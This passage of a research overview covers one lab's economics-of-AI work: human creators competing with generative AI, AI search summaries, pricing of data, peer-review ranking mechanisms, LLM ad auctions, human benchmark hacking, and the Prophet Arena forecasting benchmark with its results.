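| Likes per impression | +1.13% |
| Impressions of new videos | +0.76% |
| Impressions of videos under two hours old | +3.7% |
| Topics watched per user | +0.71% |
| Daily active creators with over 1,000 followers | +0.17% |
| Other daily active creators | +0.06% |

The gains for users were statistically significant. The theory is about creators changing what they make, and whether they did so is less clear. Showing users a wider choice of videos could have produced the extra likes by itself. Activity among the more popular creators rose from 0.2% below the control arm in the first week to 0.48% above it in the third, which fits a delayed response, but three weeks is too short to tell. The lab does not seem to have published any live results for backward rewards.

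### Generative AI as a competitor

Xu's AI2050 project adds a competitor that learns from the people it competes with. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, started from the Tullock contest, a standard model in which each player's share of a prize equals their share of the total effort. If human creators produce $s$ units of content, the AI produces $\alpha s^{b}$ units, where $\alpha$ measures how efficiently it uses data and $b$, between 0 and 1, how quickly it improves with more. A creator who makes $x_i$ units gets the share

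$$\frac{x_i}{s + \alpha s^{b}}$$

of the traffic. With $\alpha = 1$ and $b = 1/2$, the AI produces 10 units when people produce 100, and gets about 9% of the traffic.

The paper proves that this contest has exactly one equilibrium if extra human content improves the AI at least as fast as it attracts traffic. In a large market, the AI can reduce total human output by at most a constant factor, which the paper interprets as symbiosis. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that $b$ is at most 1. With $\alpha = 1$ and more than one unit of human content, the AI can never take more than half the traffic. The constant also gets worse as $\alpha$ rises, and in the simulations a stronger AI reduced both the output and the total earnings of human creators.

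In a second version, every creator can use the AI for free, and there may be no equilibrium. In one example, creator A switches to AI and creator B responds by working less. A's AI gets worse for lack of training data, so A goes back to making content by hand. B then switches to AI, and the cycle continues. With a single topic, and under a condition on the growth rates, there is an equilibrium in which the least efficient creators use AI. If the number of creators grows much faster than traffic, nearly all of them use it. In simulations, the few who still made content by hand earned more on average as the AI improved, because many of their competitors had left. In separate simulations with several topics, human creators moved to niche topics once the AI was strong enough.

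Esmaeili, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?*, modeled the competition over time, treating all human creators as one team facing one AI. In each round, both sides choose a topic and a user picks one of the two results. The more the team has written on a topic, the better the AI becomes at it, but old material may lose value as training data.

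For lasting topics, such as history or basic mathematics, the AI eventually catches up and the team stops creating. An efficient algorithm finds the team's most profitable plan up to that point. In one simulation, the team could work profitably for at most 561 rounds and earned about 10.9 in total, where 1 is the value of winning one user for certain. The team stops only if costs are high. At equal quality it still wins about half of the users, so it loses money only if a piece costs more than 0.5, and the simulated costs were all between 0.52 and 0.56.

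For news and other topics that date quickly, the team can stay in business indefinitely, partly by pausing so that the AI's material becomes outdated. Finding the best plan is computationally intractable under a standard assumption, but alternating short, equal periods of work and pause earns nearly half as much, because each working period earns almost as much as any equally long stretch of the best plan. In one constructed case, the team loses money overall if it creates in more than 10% of rounds. In practice, creators would have to coordinate a pause, because any one of them would gain by working while the others stopped.

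### AI summaries and the incentive to create

A search engine that answers questions itself raises a related problem, since it also controls the traffic to its sources. *Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, January 2026), whose co-authors include Xu and Fan Yao, starts from the conflict that AI summaries improve the user's experience but divert traffic from creators. If creators respond by producing less, the engine could end up with worse material to summarize.

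Other researchers have measured the lost traffic. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compares English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions as Google introduced its summaries, and estimates that the summaries cut monthly search traffic to the English articles by about 5%. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites another estimate of about 15% for Wikipedia, and a survey in which premium publishers' search traffic fell by a median of 10% year over year during eight weeks in mid-2025. The survey can't isolate the effect of the summaries. None of these figures measures whether people are writing less, the outcome that matters most in the lab's models.

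In his interview with Schmidt Sciences, Xu said the first paper had found that AI would supplement human creation and "never override it". But he also worried that people would lose the incentive to create, and asked, "who is going to provide the data for us to train those models?" The two views are compatible because creators in the paper's model keep working for their share of the traffic, which they lose when a summary makes a visit unnecessary. Xu expects licensing to replace some of the lost income. He pointed to Google's payments to Reddit and OpenAI's to news companies, and suggested that creators could bargain collectively.

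### Selling information and data

Licensing requires a price, and information is hard to price. Suppose a shop is deciding whether to stock a product that is equally likely to earn or lose 10. Stocking it has an expected profit of zero. If the shop knew the result in advance, it would stock the product only if it would earn 10, so the information is worth 5 on average. But the shop may have done some research of its own, which would make the seller's information less valuable to it, and the seller doesn't know by how much.

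Yiling Chen, Xu and Shuran Zheng (2020) studied this problem for a buyer with a limited budget. They found, according to *The Economics of Machine Learning*, that the seller earns the most by acting as a paid consultant who recommends an action instead of handing over the information. This can work partly because advice tailored to a buyer's stated situation is less useful to a buyer who misstated it. The payment rules vary with the setting, but the seller can compute the best scheme with a single linear program of manageable size. An earlier method, for buyers without budget limits, needed exponentially large linear programs.

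Raw data is harder to sell because the buyer and seller may both be unsure how good it is. Junjie Chen, Minming Li and Xu (2022) studied a seller who can test the data before the sale, for example by training a model on a sample, but must pay more for a more precise test. They found the scheme that earns the seller the most when the data is all of one kind. With several different datasets, even guaranteeing about 73% of the maximum revenue is computationally intractable. Their algorithm for that case guarantees $1/k$ of the maximum, where $k$ is the number of possible buyer types, so with five types it may earn only a fifth.

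A market may also require a value for each data point. The usual tool is the *Shapley value*, which is the average improvement a point makes to a model across all the orders in which the data could be added. Suppose a model is 50% accurate with no data, 60% with either of two points and 80% with both. Each point adds 10 percentage points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 15 percentage points.

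Overall accuracy can hide a data point's effects on individual classes. A cat photo that makes a model 4 percentage points better at recognizing cats and 4 points worse at recognizing dogs has no net effect on a balanced test. CS-Shapley, by Stephanie Schoch, Xu and Yangfeng Ji (2022), values data by focusing on each point's effect within its own class. Xu told the University of Chicago's reporter that it significantly improved results on most standard benchmarks. The values depend on the model and the test data, so they could help set a price but wouldn't be enough to determine it.

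Xu planned a marketplace that would bring this work together. By mid-2023 the lab had developed a way to search thousands of datasets for those that would improve a customer's model, and a pricing scheme meant to reduce the risk for small buyers. The 2023 survey appears to be the latest public mention of the project, and there is no sign that the marketplace opened.

### Peer review

The lab's peer review work builds on Weijie Su's *Isotonic Mechanism*, which adjusts reviewers' scores as little as possible to fit the author's own ranking. Suppose reviewers give an author's two papers 5 and 7, but the author ranks the first paper higher. The mechanism looks for new scores $a$ and $b$ that minimize

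$$(a-5)^2 + (b-7)^2 \quad \text{subject to } a \geq b.$$

The answer is 6 for both. If the author had ranked the second paper higher, the scores would have stayed at 5 and 7.

An author might rank their papers falsely to raise a weak paper's score. Su's proof that honesty is best assumes that authors know which of their papers are better and that each extra point is worth at least as much to them as the one before, so that they like a 5 and a 7 at least as much as two 6s. A conference's cut-off for acceptance can break the second assumption. Suppose a false ranking turns a 5 and a 7 into two 6s. With a cut-off of 6.5, the author loses the good paper's place, but with a cut-off of 6, both papers get in.

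Co-authorship makes the mechanism harder to apply because co-authors may disagree, and each has a different list of papers. In *An Isotonic Mechanism for Overlapping Ownership* (2023), Jibang Wu, Xu, Yifan Guo and Su divided the submissions into blocks of papers that share a set of authors. For example, if Ann wrote three papers with Bob and two with Carol, she would rank the three papers with Bob separately from the two with Carol. For each block, the mechanism adjusts the scores using each author's ranking in turn, then takes a weighted average of the results.

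Honest ranking is then an equilibrium under assumptions like those for a single author, and no other equilibrium makes any author better off. However, the organizers never learn how Ann would compare papers from different blocks. Finding the best division into blocks is computationally intractable in general, but a fast algorithm finds a division that is provably close to optimal.

The mechanism has since moved toward use at ICML. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) describes a survey in which authors ranked 2,592 of the conference's 6,538 submissions. The adjusted scores had substantially lower estimated errors than the raw scores, though the researchers had to use a proxy for each paper's true quality. Authors also had less reason to lie in the survey than they would if their rankings affected acceptance.

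ICML 2026 was a more demanding test because the organizers considered the adjusted scores in their decisions. *Rejoinder* (2026), the research team's reply to comments on the 2023 study, reports that only 24.3% of authors in 2023 had two or more submissions to rank, but their rankings could have covered 77% of all papers. The reply also suggests using the lab's block method to split a prolific author's papers by topic, though it is unclear whether the 2026 trial did so. In May, the team expected to report its findings later in the year.

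## Auctions, persuasion and forecasting with language models

The lab's early papers on language models address familiar questions, including how to divide influence over a text among companies that all want to appear in it.

### Auctions for generated text

An ordinary advertising auction sells a fixed slot, but if an AI assistant writes a travel recommendation, an airline and a resort may both want to influence the wording. Neither could list what every possible paragraph is worth to it. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, which won the Web Conference award. In their auction, a language model represents each advertiser's preferences, and the advertiser bids a single number. The auction then runs one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

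One of their rules averages the advertisers' probabilities for the next token, weighted by their bids. If the airline bids 2 and its model gives "fly" a 60% chance, while the resort bids 1 and its model gives "fly" a 10% chance, the combined probability is $(2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.1)/3$, or about 43%. A higher bid from the airline would move it closer to 60%. They proved that two desirable incentive properties are equivalent to the condition that a higher bid always moves the output toward the bidder's preferences. The condition also allows a version of the second-price auction, in which a bidder's payment depends on the lowest bid that would have been enough. They demonstrated the design on a publicly available model but not with real advertisers.

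### Persuasive house listings

In the lab's earlier theory of persuasion, a sender chose among a few possible signals, but a real estate agent has to write a whole description. *Grounded Persuasive Language Generation for Automated Marketing* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that writes these descriptions in three steps. It predicts which features of a house are worth promoting, based on how human experts write listings. It then matches those features to a particular buyer's preferences and writes the text, keeping to the facts and adding details that stand out locally.

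In experiments, potential home buyers preferred the system's descriptions to those of human experts by a clear margin, and the two were equally accurate. This is fairly good evidence that a model can write attractive copy without inventing anything, but weaker evidence about whether buyers benefit. As in the example of the platform recommending products, a seller can mislead nobody and still keep most of the gain by choosing what to emphasize.

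### Benchmark hacking

Contests give people another reason to look better than they are. A team can climb a machine learning leaderboard by tuning its model to the test, without making it any better at the underlying task. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests*, treated this as a problem of incentives. In their model, a contestant's average score is

$$\mu = \nu(a, \theta) + \xi(b; \gamma),$$

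where $a$ is creative effort, such as devising a new algorithm, and $b$ is mechanistic effort, such as trying thousands of settings. The contestant's private expertise $\theta$ makes creative effort more productive but doesn't help with mechanistic effort. Better AI tools, represented by $\gamma$, raise only the mechanistic part.

Qiu and colleagues define benchmark hacking as contestants putting in more mechanistic effort because of competition than they would working alone. In the paper's equilibrium, the contestants who do this are exactly those below a certain level of expertise. Contestants put in more creative effort when more of the prize money goes to the top ranks.

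The paper, since retitled *Performance Manipulation*, now applies the argument to hiring. While AI tools are weak, experts can raise their scores more easily than others can, so an employer can still learn something from a take-home test. Once the tools are strong enough, routine work raises anyone's score by more than original thinking does. All candidates then do the same routine work, and the employer can no longer tell from their scores who is better. *Performance Manipulation* therefore advises employers to set tests in which creative work dominates.

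Their evidence comes from nearly 1,500 scripts submitted to Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning contests. They had a language model count the creative and mechanistic techniques in each script, then checked its judgments against those of people and other models. Stronger contestants used 50% to 100% more creative techniques, depending on the analysis, but about the same number of mechanistic ones. Because the contests took place before ChatGPT set off the surge in generative AI, they can be used to test only the part of the theory about weak tools, and the predicted collapse is supported only by the proof.

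### How Prophet Arena works

The main idea behind the Prophet Arena benchmark is that nobody can tune a model to answers that don't exist yet, a point Xu made in the University of Chicago's article about it.

Each day the system adds 20 events from Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts on real-world outcomes. The selection favors heavily traded events, recurring formats and a mix of subjects. One event can contain many yes/no markets, such as one for each team in "Who will win the NBA championship?" A Yes contract pays $1 if the outcome happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 80 cents implies a probability of about 80%.

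A search agent (GPT-4o in the published tests) then collects recent news about the event, and the system adds the current market prices. Every model receives the same package, so differences in their scores reflect how they use information rather than how well they find it. The model gives a probability for each market and a short explanation. It forecasts again each time half the remaining time has passed, so a model that first forecasts 16 days ahead does so again at 8 days, 4 days and so on, until too little time remains. The forecasts are scored after the event.

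Language models can make very different forecasts from the same information. The models gave probabilities from 35% to 75% that AI regulation would become federal law before 2026.

The main measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. For an event with $m$ markets it is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(p_j - o_j)^2,$$

where $p_j$ is the forecast for market $j$, and $o_j$ is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Prophet Arena then averages across events. Lower is better: a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the outcome happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a constant answer of 50% always scores 0.25. The Brier score also penalizes overconfidence, which a simple count of correct answers would miss. If something has a 60% chance of happening, forecasts of 60% and 100% both amount to picking Yes and are right equally often. Their expected Brier scores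 are 0.24 and 0.40.

*Calibration error* measures how closely the frequency of outcomes matches the forecasts. The lab sorts forecasts into probability bands, finds each band's gap between the average forecast and the share of outcomes that happened, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more forecasts. If 60 of 100 outcomes forecast at 70% happen, the gap is 0.10. Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. If half of all markets end in Yes, someone who always answers 50% has no calibration error.

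*Average return* is the average amount a person would get back per market by betting $1 on each one according to the forecasts, so 1 is break-even. With a forecast $p$ and prices $q_Y$ for Yes and $q_N$ for No, the person buys Yes if $p/q_Y \geq (1-p)/q_N$ and No otherwise.

In one soccer match, OpenAI's o3-mini gave Toronto FC a 30% chance of winning when the market price was 11 cents. By the model's estimate, a dollar spent on Yes would return $0.30/0.11$, or about $2.73, on average. If No cost 89 cents, a dollar spent on it would return only about $0.79. The rule therefore buys Yes, even though the model's estimate made a Toronto win unlikely. Toronto won, so each 11-cent contract paid $1, about nine times the stake. One win like this proves little, because such a bet would succeed about one time in nine even if the market's 11% was exactly right, and with many models betting on many matches,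 some long shots were bound to win.

### The October 2025 results

In August 2025, soon after the launch, Harvey (2025) called the results "humbling" in *Can AI Predict the Future?*. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* gives a fuller evaluation, covering 23 models and 1,367 events that ended before October 11, 2025. The table lists the five models highlighted in that paper, with 95% confidence intervals where available.

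| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 ± 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.943 ± 0.042 |
| Market prices | 0.187 ± 0.006 | 0.069 | 0.899 ± 0.043 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 ± 0.005 | 0.043 | 0.864 ± 0.052 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 ± 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.909 ± 0.101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 ± 0.007 | 0.067 | 0.883 ± 0.053 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 ± 0.008 | 0.060 | 0.805 ± 0.040 |

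GPT-5 and the market performed too similarly to tell which was better. Betting on GPT-5's forecasts lost nearly 6 cents per dollar on average (a return of 0.943), and even the upper end of the interval for that return was a loss.

On the Brier score alone, the best models had matched the market, but they were given the market's prices. A program that ignored the news and repeated the price would have scored 0.187, ahead of four of the five models in the table. Boris Power of OpenAI called Prophet Arena "the only benchmark that can't be hacked". That is true of memorizing answers, but a model can still score well by copying the market price.

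The prices also seem to have contributed most to the quality of the forecasts. On a sample of 100 events, models made forecasts with prices, with news, with both and with neither. They did best with both, but nearly as well on average with prices alone. Adding news mainly made the quality of the forecasts more consistent.

Sports made up 76% of the events and politics only 7%, or roughly 100 events. The authors found similar patterns after giving other subjects more weight, but with so few political events, the results are much weaker evidence about the political and economic questions for which people might most want forecasts.

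Several leading models forecast better than the market well before the outcome, but market prices reflected breaking news faster, and the market overtook the models as the outcome approached. The authors left out forecasts from the last three hours because those mostly test access to live information. Leaving them out is reasonable for a test of reasoning, but it removes part of the period when the market is strongest.

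One weakness was that most models gave less extreme probabilities than the market, even for outcomes the market priced as nearly certain. Another was unreliable recall of past events. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly recalled which song had reached number one in July 2023, but treated a chart dated July 15 as the one for July 13. Llama-4-Scout reported recognizing past events in every category, but almost everything it recalled about weather and politics was wrong.

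Another language model graded the reasoning behind the forecasts on a five-point scale. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both got 3.66 for extracting evidence, but GPT-5 got 4.14 for combining it and Gemini got 3.19. The weaker models therefore probably struggled most with deciding what the news implied. Human graders broadly agreed with the grading model's ratings on a sample of 170 forecasts.

ICLR's website has several versions of the *LLM-as-a-Prophet* abstract, which summarize these findings differently. In one, many models "struggle to reach parity with market forecasts", while two others describe the models' "impressive forecasting capabilities". None of these entries names a track, but ML Anthology lists the paper under ICLR 2026 itself, so it was probably in the main conference. Some of the duplicate entries may be workshop presentations.

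### Turning accuracy into profit

GPT-5 forecast about as well as the market but still lost money, possibly in part because the betting rule stakes one dollar whether the model and the market disagree by 1 percentage point or 40. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), including Xu, worked out how bet sizes should vary.

For a yes/no market with forecast $p$ and price $q$, their strategy for the Brier score is to buy contracts in proportion to $p - q$, with a negative number meaning No contracts. If the forecaster buys $2(p-q)$ contracts and the outcome is $o$, the profit before trading costs is

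$$2(p-q)(o-q) = \left[(q-o)^2 - (p-o)^2\right] + (p-q)^2.$$

The bracket is the market's squared error minus the forecaster's, so over many markets it averages above zero for a forecaster with the better Brier score. The last term is never negative and grows with the size of the disagreement. A forecaster who beats the market on the Brier score will therefore make money, as long as trading costs don't exceed the last term. For Toronto FC, the strategy buys 0.38 contracts for about 4 cents and makes about 34 cents. Gu and colleagues also proved that, for each scoring rule of this type, essentially no other strategy guarantees an expected profit to every forecaster who beats the market.

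The same equation explains how a less accurate forecaster can profit. Suppose an outcome has a true chance of 60%, the price is 50 cents and a model forecasts 90%. The model's forecast is further from the truth than the market price, but buying Yes is still profitable on average.

The researchers tested the strategy on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models, using real prices but assuming that the bets wouldn't move them. Three newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had slightly better Brier scores than the market and simulated returns of 39%, 29% and 27%, respectively. GPT-5.5, with one version of its instructions, returned 17% despite scoring slightly worse than the market. Most of the models lost money.

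These results clearly improve on those from October 2025, when GPT-5's lead was within the margin of error. But the new leads are small, and with 18 models and several versions of the instructions, one or two could have come out ahead by luck. GPT-5.6 Sol led by 0.0033, with an interval that starts at 0.0003.

The team also ran a live test on Kalshi, where one of the authors works. Over 26 days in April and May 2026, an agent using Gemini 3 turned $200 into $360.67 after fees, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. The agent made money despite fees and gaps between buying and selling prices, but so much of the profit came from a few trades that the result is weak evidence of lasting skill. Larger bets would also have moved the prices.

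### Wider use and other tests

The original benchmark fixes the information that each model sees. In May 2026, the lab opened the platform to full agents through Prophet Hacks, a 32-hour hackathon at the University of Chicago. Teams built either a forecasting agent or a trading agent that started with a $10,000 portfolio. The agents were to run on live questions for two weeks, with the winners announced on June 1.

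The winners, Hanson Wen of Berkeley and James Gui of USC, earned a place on the program of *Forecasting as a New Frontier of Intelligence*, a 2026 ICML workshop in Seoul that Xu helped organize. Its website dates the result to May 18, one day after the building period ended. Either the organizers chose the winners early or the date is wrong, so it is unclear how much live forecasting the result reflects. The workshop accepted 84 papers, including the one on profits, which suggests that AI forecasting has become a sizable research area.

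Other tests compare AI with skilled people instead of market prices. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a tournament from January to April 2026 in which 173 bots answered 297 questions. A team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of those questions and beat the leading bots. AI had already caught up with skilled people in some other settings. According to the speaker biographies for ICML's workshop, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater matched *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a benchmark called ForecastBench. A system from the startup Mantic placed fourth in a Metaculus contest against 539 people.
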